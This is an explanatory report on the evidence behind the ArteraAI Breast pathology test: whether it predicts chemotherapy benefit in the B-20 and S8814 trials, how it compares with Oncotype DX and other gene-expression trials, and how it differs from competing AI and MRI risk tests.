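In the other studies, too, the score's hazard ratio fell only slightly after adjustment for the clinical facts. It went from 2.06 to 1.94 in B-14, from 2.31 to 2.06 in B-39, and from 2.3 to 2.2 in the early PlanB and ADAPT model. Adjustment would have brought these ratios down to about 1 if the score only repackaged age, tumor size and lymph node status.

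A hazard ratio that remains significant after adjustment, or a very small p-value, shows that the images add some information, but not that they add enough to change treatment. The most useful evidence for that would be how many patients move between low and high risk when the images are added to the clinical facts, and whether those who move up do worse than those who move down. Artera has not published this for any of these trials.

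Full journal articles might supply such details, since the results from ABCSG-8, B-14 and B-39 have appeared only as conference abstracts. In early December 2026, the newest items on Artera's news page included no journal article validating the breast test. The company has presented more abstracts, including one on women with affected nodes and another comparing the software with the Recurrence Score (Artera, 2026). The comparison with clinical facts needs no new patients, because Artera could fit a model with age, tumour size, nodal status and grade to data from its older trials, apply it to the US study, and report the result next to the software's.

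## Can it tell who benefits from chemotherapy?

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast to estimate risk, not to predict who will benefit from chemotherapy. Artera claims elsewhere that its model can predict this. The evidence so far is promising but weak, and comes from two old American trials that assigned chemotherapy at random.

### What the news reports said

HealthDay (2026) wrongly described the FDA-cleared breast software as a "prognostic and predictive cancer test". Artera's press release uses nearly those words to describe the company, which also sells a prostate test as predictive. The FDA judged the breast software on the separate study of 1,271 patients. HealthDay instead reported that the decision rested on conference data from 12,000 patients in six trials, which Artera had used to build the model.

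The Week's *Breast cancer treatment* (2026) described the test as a way to tell which patients need aggressive chemotherapy and which can safely avoid it. Medical Device Network linked the risk score to finding the patients most likely to benefit.

This is partly true, because if chemotherapy cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, a prognostic test identifies the patients with the most to gain. The health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan takes this view in a coverage policy, putting the reduction in ten-year breast cancer deaths at 30% whatever the patient's prognosis. But "safely avoid" suggests that the drugs don't work in low-risk patients, which only a predictive test can show.

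### The version Artera sells as predictive

Artera also runs a breast test in its own laboratory in Florida. The FDA has not cleared this version, which Artera advertises as "Validated as Predictive for Chemotherapy Benefit".

For some patients, the laboratory's report includes a graph with two curves showing the risk of distant metastasis at each score, with and without chemotherapy. Artera says in its guide to the report that the risk group predicts chemotherapy benefit in patients aged 50 or over with no affected lymph nodes. Only one of the three versions of the report in the guide has the graph, so the company probably leaves it out for patients outside this group.

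The guide also confirms that, at least for the laboratory test, "high risk" includes the group Artera used to call intermediate. It shows that the laboratory test has one advantage over the cleared software, because its individual risk estimates come only from patients who had endocrine therapy alone, unlike the percentages on the software's report.

Both versions divide patients at a score of about 30. A doctor could therefore look up the cleared software's score on the laboratory test's chemotherapy curves, although the FDA's review did not cover that use.

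### The B-20 trial

The curves come from NSABP B-20, which enrolled women between 1988 and 1993 with HR-positive cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes. One group took tamoxifen alone, another took tamoxifen with methotrexate and fluorouracil, and a third took tamoxifen with CMF, which adds cyclophosphamide to those two drugs. The trial assigned treatments at random, so the groups can be compared fairly. This is its big advantage over the FDA's clinical study, in which doctors chose the treatment.

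Geyer, Filipits and colleagues ran Artera's model on stored slides from B-20 and presented the results at the San Antonio Breast Cancer Symposium in December 2025. Artera had not used this trial to train the model or set its cut-off.

The model again separated patients by risk. High-risk patients developed distant metastases at 3.97 times the rate of low-risk patients (95% confidence interval 2.57 to 6.16), and intermediate-risk patients at 2.78 times the rate (1.47 to 5.23). The researchers then tested whether the effect of chemotherapy depended on the score, using the score both as a continuous number and to split patients into low risk and everyone else. Neither test found a statistically significant interaction between the score and chemotherapy.

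That doesn't prove that chemotherapy works equally well at every score, because interaction tests have low statistical power. To detect a difference in effect between two halves of a trial, researchers need about four times as many patients as they need to detect an overall effect of the same size. Still, this was the most direct test of Artera's claim, and the result did not support the claim.

### The result in patients aged 50 and over

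In an exploratory analysis, Geyer and colleagues also looked at older and younger patients separately. Among those aged 50 or over, the interaction was significant (p = 0.01). The model rated 32% of these patients as intermediate or high risk.

The reported rates imply that CMF lowered the ten-year risk for the two risk groups combined from about 10.1% to 8.0%, a cut of about a fifth. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives a calculated risk for each group, assuming CMF had made the same proportional cut in both.

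| Patients aged 50 or over | Tamoxifen alone | Tamoxifen plus CMF | Tamoxifen plus CMF, if it worked equally well in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate or high risk | 21% | 10% | 16.5% |
| Low risk | 5% | 7% | 3.9% |

Chemotherapy had a large benefit in the higher-risk group. It lowered the risk of metastasis by 11 percentage points, so treating about nine patients would prevent one metastasis. If chemotherapy had worked equally well in both groups, the reduction would have been 4.5 points, or one metastasis prevented for every 22 patients treated.

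In the low-risk group, patients who had chemotherapy did slightly worse, by two points. Chemotherapy is unlikely to cause metastases, so the difference is probably due to chance, and any benefit was probably too small to detect.

The size of the difference in chemotherapy's effect between the two groups is very uncertain. Chemotherapy multiplied the risk by 0.48 in the higher-risk group (10/21) and by 1.4 in the low-risk group (7/5), a ratio of about 2.9 between the two effects. The interaction's p-value of 0.01 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 1.3 to 6.7 for that ratio.

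The researchers report at least four interaction tests: two in the whole trial, one in older patients and one in younger patients. A p-value of 0.01 in one of four tests is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. A simple correction multiplies it by four, which gives 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the researchers also tried other subgroups, that correction is too small.

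The interaction was significant in patients aged 50 or over but not in those under 50. This doesn't establish that the two age groups differ, because the younger group may have had too few metastases for the interaction to reach significance. To show that age matters, the researchers would have to test whether the interaction changes with age, and they report no such test.

### Why age could matter

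Dividing the patients at age 50 roughly separates women before and after menopause, which matters because chemotherapy often damages the ovaries. Before menopause, the ovaries make most of a woman's oestrogen. If chemotherapy stops them working, even temporarily, an HR-positive cancer loses its main source of the hormone that makes it grow. Chemotherapy therefore acts partly as endocrine therapy in younger women.

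That part of the benefit depends on the woman's ovaries and on how strongly her cancer depends on oestrogen. It has little to do with how fast the tumour is growing, so a low-risk patient could also gain from it. This fits the B-20 results, in which chemotherapy helped women under 50 in both the low-risk and higher-risk groups.

After menopause the ovaries make little oestrogen, so chemotherapy has to work by killing cancer cells. The usual drugs kill dividing cells, which a pathologist can see on a slide. A model trained on slides could therefore plausibly give higher scores to the tumours that chemotherapy can kill. An expert quoted by Targeted Oncology (2026) said that prognosis had turned out to be "quite easy" and prediction "really quite difficult", but that prediction was easier when the biomarker was related to how the treatment works.

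However, Artera trained its model to predict metastasis, not response to chemotherapy, so any ability to recognise tumours that respond is a by-product. The score also uses age, tumour size and nodal status, none of which has an obvious connection with how well the drugs kill cancer cells.

The ovarian explanation also limits how well B-20's results apply to younger women now. In B-20, they took tamoxifen without the drugs that doctors can now use to shut down the ovaries. Chemotherapy may add less for women who take those drugs than it did in the trial. *OPTIMA Study Finds Genomic Test May Spare Certain Breast Cancer Patients* (Meredith, 2026) reports new results on this question from OPTIMA, a trial of a gene-expression test.

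Age is only a stand-in for menopause, which comes at about 51 on average, so some women in the older B-20 group still had working ovaries and some in the younger group did not. Lin, an investigator on another study of Artera's model, told AJMC that the model was predictive in "postmenopausal" patients in B-20, but Geyer and colleagues divided the patients by age in that analysis. If the ovaries are the explanation, dividing the patients by menopausal status should give a clearer result.

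### How the claim grew

Geyer and colleagues conclude that the model "was not predictive of chemotherapy benefit in the entire population". Yet in their last sentence, they say the findings support the potential use of the model, in place of gene-expression tests, to guide chemotherapy decisions in older patients with clear nodes. This goes further than their evidence allows, because an exploratory subgroup result can justify another study but is not enough to replace a test that already has better evidence.

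Artera's public statements mostly leave out the doubts. When Artera announced the B-20 results in November 2025, it wrote of the model's "prognostic and predictive power" and reported the 52% relative reduction in the higher-risk group, noting that this applied to patients aged 50 and older. It did not mention that the model had failed to predict benefit in the trial as a whole, that the age analysis was exploratory, or what the result was in women under 50.

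On its web page for the laboratory test, Artera says the model showed "strong independent prognostic and predictive performance" in B-20. It then describes the benefit in "a key patient cohort", which it defines in a note.

When the FDA cleared the software, the company was more careful, writing only that the data showed "the potential to inform chemotherapy benefit in certain patient populations" (Artera, 2026). This is close to the trial's findings. Artera had good reason for caution, since predicting chemotherapy benefit is outside the indication.

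Leaving out the result in younger women is the omission most likely to hurt someone. The cleared software gives risk scores to women of any adult age. A doctor who has heard that low-risk patients don't benefit from chemotherapy might advise a 45-year-old with a low-risk result to skip it for that reason. In B-20, low-risk women her age did benefit. She may still be right to decline chemotherapy if her actual risk is low enough that the benefit would be tiny.

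### A second trial: S8814

A subgroup finding is much more believable if it recurs in new patients. S8814, a trial run by the cancer research network SWOG, can test this. It randomly assigned postmenopausal women with HR-positive cancer and affected lymph nodes to tamoxifen with or without chemotherapy. If the model predicts chemotherapy benefit after menopause, it should do so in this trial.

Corey Speers, a radiation oncologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, presented the analysis at the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) annual meeting in June 2026. The researchers kept the model and its cut-offs fixed and combined the intermediate and high groups into one "non-low" group, as in B-20.

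In The Pathologist's *ASCO 2026* (2026), Speers reports that 74% of the low-risk group were alive and free of disease after ten years, compared with 50% of the non-low group. The model remained prognostic after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour size and nodal status. Low-risk women did about equally well with and without chemotherapy. In the non-low group, chemotherapy cut the ten-year risk of recurrence or death by 23%, and by 26% among women with one to three affected nodes.

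Speers gives no patient numbers, no confidence intervals and no interaction test, either there or in VJOncology's *MMAI model validation for chemotherapy benefit prediction in breast cancer* (2026). (VJOncology's automatic transcript also writes "MammaPrint" where Speers is talking about Artera's model, so readers could easily credit the results to the wrong test.)

Without those numbers, the 23% is hard to interpret. To distinguish a reduction of that size from no effect, researchers need about 225 recurrences or deaths in the group. If half of the non-low patients had one of these events within ten years, the study would need about 450 such patients. An earlier study of Oncotype DX in the same trial had only 367 patients across all risk levels. Speers's team may have had more, since slides are easier to get than tissue for gene tests.

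Even if the 23% is real, it is no better than the average benefit that insurers and trialists already expect from chemotherapy across all patients. So the claim that the model predicts benefit depends almost entirely on the low-risk group, where Speers reports overlapping curves. The curves can overlap because chemotherapy doesn't work in that group, or because the group had too few events to show a difference. An interaction test would help distinguish between these explanations.

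The Oncotype DX study is an example of such a report. According to *Utility of the 21-Gene Recurrence Score in Node-Positive Breast Cancer*, the hazard ratio for chemotherapy was 1.02 in women with scores below 18 and 0.59 in those with scores of 31 or more. The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.053 over the whole follow-up and 0.029 in the first five years. The confidence interval for the low scores ran from 0.54 to 1.93, so readers could see that the "no benefit" finding was shaky and that chemotherapy could still have prevented almost half of the recurrences and deaths in that group.

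SWOG notes that a later trial, RxPONDER, confirmed the value of Oncotype DX in patients with affected lymph nodes. Stored samples from old trials can therefore yield findings that later prove correct, and the same might happen with Artera's model. But doctors couldn't rely on the Oncotype DX result until the later trial confirmed it.

Speers told The Pathologist that the model "appeared to identify" differences in benefit. He was less cautious with VJOncology, saying that low-risk patients "had no benefit from chemotherapy" and were appropriate candidates for less treatment. He also described the model as already validated for chemotherapy benefit in B-20, overlooking the negative result in the trial as a whole.

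In the disclosures for ASCO's *External validation of a MMAI model for prognosis and chemotherapy benefit prediction*, five of the 14 authors list Artera as an employer and own stock in it. Speers lists no financial tie to the company, and another author owns stock in its competitor Ataraxis. Company involvement is normal for a study of a commercial test and doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes the missing numbers more important, because outsiders can't check the result without them.

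As of early December 2026, neither analysis appears to have been published in a journal, and Artera does not seem to have announced any further chemotherapy results for this year's San Antonio symposium.

### How far the two trials agree

In both trials, chemotherapy helped patients above the cut-off and did not visibly help those below it. This result should not be dismissed as data dredging, because the model was locked, chemotherapy was assigned at random, and the pattern seen in older women with clear nodes in B-20 appeared again in postmenopausal women with affected nodes in S8814.

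But the B-20 figures are for distant metastasis, which the model was trained to predict, while the S8814 figures are for disease-free survival, which also counts cancer that returns in the breast and deaths from any cause. Chemotherapy can't prevent a death from heart disease, so its effect on disease-free survival tends to look smaller. This may explain part of the gap between the 52% reduction in B-20 and the 23% reduction in S8814. The rest could be chance, since the most striking result from a subgroup search usually shrinks in new data.

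Another complication is that B-20 enrolled its patients before laboratories routinely tested for HER2, so some of them probably had HER2-positive cancer. These tumours tend to grow fast, and chemotherapy may work better against them than against most others. Geyer, Tang and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the Oncotype DX results from B-20 to address this problem in *21-Gene assay as predictor of chemotherapy benefit in HER2-negative breast cancer*. If HER2-positive patients remained in Artera's analysis and got high scores, they could account for some of the benefit in the higher-risk group. Today these patients would get drugs that target HER2 and would not qualify for Artera's test.

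Treatment has changed too. Doctors now seldom use CMF, and most postmenopausal patients take an aromatase inhibitor instead of tamoxifen. Modern chemotherapy is more effective, but better endocrine therapy leaves less risk for chemotherapy to reduce. The absolute effects in the two trials therefore almost certainly don't carry over to current patients, though the proportional effects may.

### Where prediction would change the decision

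The FDA's clinical study gives more recent risks. Low-risk patients who had only endocrine therapy had a 2.8% risk of distant metastasis at ten years. If chemotherapy removed 30% of that risk, the gain would be 0.8 percentage points, and about 120 patients would need chemotherapy to prevent one metastasis. Most people would turn down chemotherapy for a gain that small. A doctor can therefore advise against it based on the prognosis alone, because it hardly matters whether the true benefit is 0.8 points or zero.

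The size of chemotherapy's benefit matters more for high-risk patients. Those who had only endocrine therapy had a 12.4% risk of metastasis within ten years. If chemotherapy halves that risk, roughly as it did in older higher-risk patients in B-20, about 16 patients need treatment to prevent one metastasis. If it reduces the risk by only a fifth, the number is about 40, and some patients who would accept chemotherapy at the first figure would refuse it at the second.

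Whether the test can predict benefit from chemotherapy matters most for women with affected nodes and a low-risk result. In S8814, about 26% of the low-risk group had a recurrence or died within ten years, a rate most people would not consider low. If chemotherapy prevented even 15% of those events, it would spare about four women in every 100 a recurrence or death in that time. Today's patients with one to three affected nodes probably have a better outlook than the women in S8814, some of whom had more affected nodes. But a doctor who leaves out chemotherapy for such a patient because it "doesn't work" in low-risk disease is relying on one pair of overlapping curves, from a group whose size Speers did not give in either interview.

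## How does it compare with gene-expression tests and other AI tests?

Gene-expression tests have much better evidence for guiding decisions about chemotherapy. In four large trials, the test result helped determine who had chemotherapy, and researchers followed the patients for years. Artera has reported no such trial. One small study has compared its model directly with Oncotype DX and suggests that the model adds information about risk, but the study can't show that patients would get better treatment if doctors used the model.

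### Four trials of gene-expression tests

The best-known trial is TAILORx, which tested Oncotype DX in 10,273 patients with no affected lymph nodes. According to JNCCN 360, patients with a Recurrence Score of 10 or less had endocrine therapy alone, and patients with a score of 26 or more also had chemotherapy. The trial randomly assigned patients with scores of 11 to 25 to endocrine therapy either alone or with chemotherapy.

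RxPONDER used a similar design for women with one to three affected nodes. About 5,000 women with scores of 25 or less had endocrine therapy, and a random half also had chemotherapy. The comparison excluded women with higher scores because doctors already thought they needed chemotherapy.

MINDACT tested MammaPrint in 6,693 women with up to three affected lymph nodes. Doctors assessed each woman's risk from clinical facts such as tumour size and grade, and separately with the gene test. Women with two low results skipped chemotherapy and women with two high results had it. When the results disagreed, women were randomly assigned to follow one or the other. The most important group was the 1,550 women with a high clinical risk but a low MammaPrint result.

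OPTIMA is the newest of the four, with first results presented at the ASCO meeting in May 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial*, it enrolled 4,429 people aged 40 or over with up to nine affected nodes. People with clear nodes could join only if their tumour was larger than 3 cm. Everyone in the trial had endocrine therapy. In one half, all patients also had chemotherapy, while in the other half, only those with a Prosigna score above 60 did.

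These are the main results for patients who could be candidates for skipping chemotherapy:

| Trial and group | Outcome | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, score 11–25 | Free of distant recurrence at 9 years | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| RxPONDER, postmenopausal | Alive and free of invasive cancer at 5 years | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| RxPONDER, premenopausal | Alive and free of invasive cancer at 5 years | 89.0% | 93.9% |
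| MINDACT, high clinical risk, low MammaPrint risk | Alive and free of distant metastasis at 8 years | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| OPTIMA, low Prosigna score | Alive and free of invasive breast cancer at 5 years | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Chemotherapy made little difference in most of these groups. ECOG-ACRIN, the research group that ran TAILORx, concludes that patients with no cancer in their lymph nodes and a score of 25 or less can avoid chemotherapy if they are postmenopausal or over 50.

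Younger women are the exception. In RxPONDER, chemotherapy added almost five percentage points for premenopausal women. In MINDACT, it added about five points for women aged 50 or under and almost nothing for older women. Younger women with scores of 16 to 25 also seemed to benefit in TAILORx. As in B-20, part of the benefit may have come from chemotherapy shutting down the ovaries.

OPTIMA comes closest to testing that explanation because, unlike the other trials, it required premenopausal patients to have at least three years of treatment to suppress the ovaries (Kalinsky, 2026, *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer*). Among premenopausal women with a low Prosigna score, 94.2% of the test-guided group were alive and free of invasive breast cancer at five years, compared with 95.5% of those assigned to chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 1.04, so chemotherapy had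 little visible effect once the ovaries were suppressed. But the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.80, so a real benefit is still possible. The trial also has no information on women under 40 (CancerNetwork, 2026).

Jame Abraham, a breast oncologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The ASCO Post that the four trials, which included 18,000 patients in total, show that ovarian suppression plus endocrine therapy is no worse than chemotherapy for patients with a favourable gene-test result. This overstates the evidence, because only OPTIMA required ovarian suppression.

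OPTIMA was a *non-inferiority* trial. The researchers decided in advance how much worse the test-guided policy could be and still be acceptable, then checked that the results ruled out a bigger loss. The policy passed in the trial as a whole, with a hazard ratio of 1.03. That comparison was fairly easy to pass, because patients with high scores had chemotherapy in both halves of the trial and so couldn't show any difference. The policy also passed a stricter test among patients with low scores, about two thirds of the total, with a hazard ratio of 1.06.

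The median follow-up was only four years, so fewer than half of the patients have reached the five-year point in the table. Abraham called this a limitation in a disease that often returns late. Robert Stein, who presented the trial, replied that, according to the EBCTCG's pooled data, chemotherapy prevents recurrences mostly in the first five years. If so, many more patients will have recurrences after that, but the gap between the two policies probably won't grow much. Stein estimated that chemotherapy would prevent at most two recurrences per 100 patients with a low score.

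### Why it matters that the test directed treatment

Artera's evidence on chemotherapy comes from B-20 and S8814, which randomly assigned chemotherapy but ended long before anyone scored the slides. They are therefore a weaker basis for leaving out chemotherapy than the four trials above.

A patient with a low result wants to know what happened to people who skipped chemotherapy because of such a result. TAILORx and OPTIMA included such people, but nobody in B-20 was treated according to Artera's score, so its data can't show how they would fare. Trials that use a test to guide treatment also include practical problems, such as failed samples and patients who refuse the advice.

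The number of patients also matters. The TAILORx researchers designed their trial to find out whether chemotherapy helps patients with midrange scores, and they answered that question with 6,711 such patients. A team working with stored slides can use only those that survive from a trial designed for another purpose. That leaves wide margins of error, as it did for the 367 patients in the Oncotype DX study of S8814.

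With stored slides, the patients' outcomes are also known before the analysis starts. Even if researchers lock the model, they can still decide afterwards which subgroup to emphasise. The TAILORx researchers had to fix the score ranges and the treatments before any patient had a recurrence.

The disadvantage of trials like TAILORx is their length. TAILORx began enrolling in 2006 and published its main result in 2018. With stored slides, researchers can get decades of follow-up almost immediately. Artera's model is now at about the stage Oncotype DX had reached before the newer trials reported results, though its result in B-20 was weaker than Oncotype DX's.

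The newer trials show that many patients with a low gene-test result can do without chemotherapy, but they provide little evidence that chemotherapy works better in patients with a high result. TAILORx and OPTIMA gave chemotherapy to everyone with a high score, so neither can show how those patients would have done without it. MINDACT randomised about 600 women with a high MammaPrint result and a low clinical risk, and chemotherapy made no clear difference to them. The case that Oncotype DX can identify the patients who gain most from chemotherapy therefore still depends heavily on the two old trials that Artera used.

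In an editorial, Wander (2025) discusses a study that used the FLEX registry to test whether MammaPrint predicts chemotherapy benefit. The researchers matched patients so that the two groups had similar clinical features. This is a reasonable way to use records from ordinary care, but matching can only balance what the records contain. If a doctor recommended chemotherapy because of something unrecorded, the comparison may be biased.

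### The direct comparison with Oncotype DX

At the same ASCO meeting, Nancy Lin presented Showalter, Piehler and colleagues' *Prognostic performance of a multimodal artificial intelligence histopathology-based tool*. The study applied Artera's model to just over 300 patients who already had a Recurrence Score. Artera says the patients were studied retrospectively and had no affected lymph nodes.

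Lin gave the results in interviews with AJMC and The Pathologist. Most patients with a Recurrence Score of 10 or less were also low risk on Artera's model (84%). Among those with scores of 11 to 25, the model rated 66% as low risk and 34% as high risk. Very few patients in either range had chemotherapy. Their ten-year risks of distant metastasis were:

| Recurrence Score | Low risk on Artera's model | High risk on Artera's model |
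|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0% | 20% |
| 11 to 25 | 2.6% | 11.4% |

The bottom row is more reliable. Its two figures average 5.6%, weighted by group size, which is almost the same as the 5.7% that *Ten-year clinical outcomes in N0 ER+ breast cancer patients* found for the same range of scores. So the patients seem typical, and the model split them into one group with about half the usual risk and another with about twice the usual risk.

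Lin does not report how many patients had each score. If the scores were distributed as in TAILORx, about 210 of the 300 patients would have scored between 11 and 25, and the model would have rated about 140 of them as low risk and 70 as high risk. At the reported rates, there would have been roughly four metastases in the low-risk group and eight in the high-risk group. Such a difference would seldom arise by chance, but with so few metastases, the true risk in the high-risk group could easily be 6% or 20%.

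The estimates in the top row are much less certain. On the same assumption, only about 50 patients scored 10 or less, and the model rated about eight of them as high risk. A 20% risk among eight people means one or two metastases, and the confidence interval would run from almost 0% to more than 50%. The 0% is also uncertain, because even if none of about 43 patients had a metastasis, the true risk could be as high as 7%.

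The right-hand column is another reason for caution. Among patients the model rated high risk, those with the lowest Recurrence Scores did worse than those with mid-range scores. There is no obvious biological reason for this, and the 20% is most likely a chance result of small numbers. Lin nevertheless cited it in both interviews as evidence that the model adds information beyond the Recurrence Score.

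Neither interview includes results for patients with scores of 26 or more. Doctors usually recommend chemotherapy to these patients. An incorrect low-risk result from Artera's model could lead some of them to refuse it, which could do more harm than an error for any other group in the comparison.

In the study by Showalter and colleagues, nine of the 14 authors declare ties to Artera. Five work there and own stock, Lin owns stock and advises the company, Showalter advises it and has a close relative in its leadership, and the other two have research funding from it. As with the S8814 study, outsiders need full patient numbers and confidence intervals to judge the results.

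Some of the patients may also have been in the study behind the FDA clearance. Two authors work for the Hoag health system and one for UVA, and either could be among the three unnamed US sites that supplied the FDA study's 1,271 patients. If the patients do overlap, the comparison with Oncotype DX would still be new, but the results would not independently confirm that the model separates high from low risk.

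### What disagreement between two tests can show

If patients with the same Recurrence Score have different outcomes depending on Artera's result, the model must contain information about risk that the score lacks. The study supports this conclusion, at least for scores of 11 to 25.

But the information may not come from the images, because Artera's model also uses age and tumour size, while the Recurrence Score is calculated from gene activity alone. A woman with a 4 cm tumour has a higher risk than a woman with a 1 cm tumour and the same score, and her doctor already knows the tumour's size. A fairer comparison would be with RSClin, a calculator that combines the Recurrence Score with clinical facts. Lin does not report one.

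The interviews also describe only what happens when doctors start with Oncotype DX and add Artera's model, which is an argument for using both tests. Lin told AJMC that a cheaper tool "can perform similarly, if not better". To support that claim, the study would have to report how accurately each test ranks the same patients when used alone.

Disagreement between the tests also doesn't show which treatment would help. Lin suggested that patients with a high model result might benefit from stronger treatment, such as longer endocrine therapy or chemotherapy. TAILORx tested chemotherapy directly in patients with Recurrence Scores of 11 to 25 and found that the rate of distant recurrence was, on average, only half a percentage point lower with it.

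An average can hide a benefit in a smaller group, though. Suppose chemotherapy cut the 11.4% risk in the model's high-risk group by 30%, or 3.4 points, and did nothing for the low-risk group. Since the high-risk group is about a third of patients in this range, the average gain would be about 1.2 points. That would correspond to a hazard ratio of about 1.27 for distant recurrence without chemotherapy, compared with chemotherapy. The ratio in TAILORx was 1.10, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.41, so a gain of that size can't be ruled out. A worthwhile benefit for the high-risk group is therefore possible, but nobody has shown it. Running the model on the TAILORx slides, which several of Artera's competitors have already used, could show whether there is one.

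Until somebody does that, replacing Oncotype DX with Artera's model could increase the use of chemotherapy, whereas much of the news coverage expected a decrease. If scores are distributed as in TAILORx, the model would rate about three in ten patients with a Recurrence Score of 25 or less as high risk. Most of those high-risk patients are over 50 and would now avoid chemotherapy based on evidence from a randomised trial. A doctor who used only Artera's model might recommend it to them.

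### Learning from outcomes or from a gene test

Developers train AI risk tests in two main ways. Artera trained its model on what happened to patients. Other developers train a model to estimate the result of an existing gene test, and rely on the evidence for that test.

In both cases, the model calculates a number, f(x), from a patient's slides and clinical facts, x. Training on outcomes usually compares the score of each patient i whose cancer spread with the scores of everyone still under observation, by trying to increase this fraction:

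exp(f(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(f(xⱼ))

The sum covers everyone in the comparison, including patient i. A model that imitates a gene test can instead learn by reducing the average squared error:

(rᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here rᵢ is the Recurrence Score the laboratory measured for patient i. The formula doesn't include outcomes, so researchers can train the model without waiting to see whether the cancer returns.

Imitation is much easier because every patient with a measured score provides a detailed example to learn from, whereas only about one in twelve of Artera's development patients had a metastasis. Shamai's *Deep learning on histopathological images* describes a model of this kind. The researchers started with a foundation model trained on 171,189 slides, then trained it further and tested it on the 8,284 TAILORx patients who remained after quality checks.

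Doctors could apply the TAILORx and RxPONDER results directly to a model's estimates if it reproduced the Recurrence Score perfectly, but only in part if it did so imperfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the model's estimates have a correlation of 0.7 with them. The typical error is then about 7 points. A patient with an estimate of 20 would have roughly a one in five chance of a true score of 26 or more, which doctors would treat quite differently. With an estimate of 10, her chance would be less than one in fifty. Such a model could be useful for finding patients who almost certainly don't need the laboratory test, and for places where nobody can get it.

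An AI model trained to estimate the Recurrence Score also tends to share the score's weaknesses. In TAILORx, the score had no prognostic value for distant recurrences after year five, according to The ASCO Post's *Can Multimodal AI Models Predict Distant Recurrence Risk*. A model trained only to estimate that score is therefore not trained to detect signs of late recurrence.

A model trained on patient outcomes can use any feature of the slide that is related to metastasis, whether or not gene expression reflects it. But it needs data from many patients with long follow-up, and its own evidence on treatment.

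### The other AI tests

The main competitors differ in what they analyse as well as in what they learned. Some are products and others exist only as research.

| Test | Inputs | Target | Patients behind it | US status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArteraAI Breast | Slides, age, tumour size, nodal status | Distant metastasis | Validated in 1,271 patients at three US sites | FDA-cleared, May 2026 |
| Caris MI Clarity | Slides, clinical facts | Distant recurrence in years 0–5 and 5–15 | Trained and validated on TAILORx and NSABP B-42 | On sale since May 2026, no FDA clearance announced at launch |
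| TAILORx combined model | Slides, clinical facts, gene activity | Early, late and overall distant recurrence | TAILORx | Research |
| AI-Path and PathClinRS | Slides, Recurrence Score, clinical facts | Distant recurrence | 6,319 patients with clear nodes | Research |
| Ataraxis Breast RISK | Slides, stage, age, receptor status, tumour type | Recurrence | Validated in 3,502 patients from five outside groups | Run in the company's own laboratory |
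| Model described by Shamai | Slides, clinical facts | Recurrence Score | TAILORx | Research |
| TumorSight Risk | MRI scan, pathology, clinical facts | Recurrence-free survival at 5 and 10 years | Validated in about 2,130 patients | FDA-cleared, October 2026 |

Caris MI Clarity is the closest commercial rival, although it is only for postmenopausal patients with no cancer in their lymph nodes. Caris Life Sciences (2026) launched it the day after the FDA cleared Artera's software. The test rates risk as low or high separately for the first five years and for the following ten. Early risk matters most for deciding on chemotherapy and late risk for deciding how long to continue endocrine therapy, so the test could help with both decisions. The B-42 trial is well suited to studying how long to continue endocrine therapy because it tested five extra years of an aromatase inhibitor.

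Caris Life Sciences combined the two approaches when training its test. It first trained models to recognise genetic features in slides, then used those features to train another model on recurrence. The company says in *Caris MI Clarity* that it both trained and validated the test on data from TAILORx and B-42. This is less demanding than a validation in new hospitals, as was the early test of Artera's model on PlanB and ADAPT.

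Two research projects combine images with gene tests instead of trying to replace the tests. The TAILORx combined model uses slide images, clinical data and the activity of up to 99 genes, 42 of which come from five commercial tests, including Oncotype DX, MammaPrint and Prosigna. AACR reports that the model gave better prognostic information than the Oncotype DX Recurrence Score. This is good evidence that the score misses some prognostic information, but a hospital using the model would still need a laboratory to measure gene activity.

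The AI-Path project combines an image model with the Recurrence Score and RSClin. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven multimodal strategy improves risk stratification in early breast cancer* reports that the combination outperformed existing tools in 6,319 patients. This is a more useful test of images than the one in Artera's study, because RSClin already includes clinical facts such as tumour size and age, so those facts can't fully explain any improvement from adding slides.

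Ataraxis Breast RISK covers more kinds of patient than Artera's software. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), its developers used data from 8,161 patients in seven countries, and it can estimate risk in several types of breast cancer, including some for which guidelines recommend no gene test. In five outside groups of patients, those rated high-risk had recurrences at 3.63 times the rate of those rated low-risk. The range of hospitals in its data is a strength compared with Artera's clinical study, in which one site supplied 81% of the patients.

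TumorSight Risk, made by SimBioSys, gives a score from 0 to 100 based on an MRI scan. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports that the test is for patients with stage I to IIIA disease and that the result can be ready before surgery. ArteraAI Breast needs tissue from the operation, so the two cleared tests could inform different decisions about the same patient.

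In TumorSight's validation study, 88.9% of low-risk patients and 69.6% of high-risk patients were free of recurrence at ten years. The high-risk group was small, with 323 patients (15% of the total). High-risk patients had recurrences at 2.81 times the rate of low-risk patients, or 2.18 times after adjustment for clinical factors (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.52). The FDA's summary of Artera's software has no comparable adjusted figure. TumorSight's study also had a larger share of Black patients than Artera's, 16% compared with 11%.

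The MRI test's results did not weaken over time in an exploratory analysis. Its hazard ratio was 2.8 in the first five years and 3.4 in the next five, whereas Artera's software seemed to separate patients less well after year five. However, the high-risk group had shrunk to 167 patients by then, and the two studies counted different events, so this is only a hint that MRI might be better at finding late risk.

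Researchers have also tried to imitate gene tests with MRI. Xu, Reid and Feiger (2026) suggest their tool could stand in for the 21-gene score when that test is unavailable. Xu and Reid also worked on the TumorSight study.

### Why published accuracy figures can't rank the tests

The tests can't be ranked simply by comparing their C-indexes, because a test's C-index can vary with the length of follow-up. In TAILORx, Oncotype DX had a C-index of 0.738 for distant recurrences in the first five years and 0.617 over the whole follow-up in the same patients.

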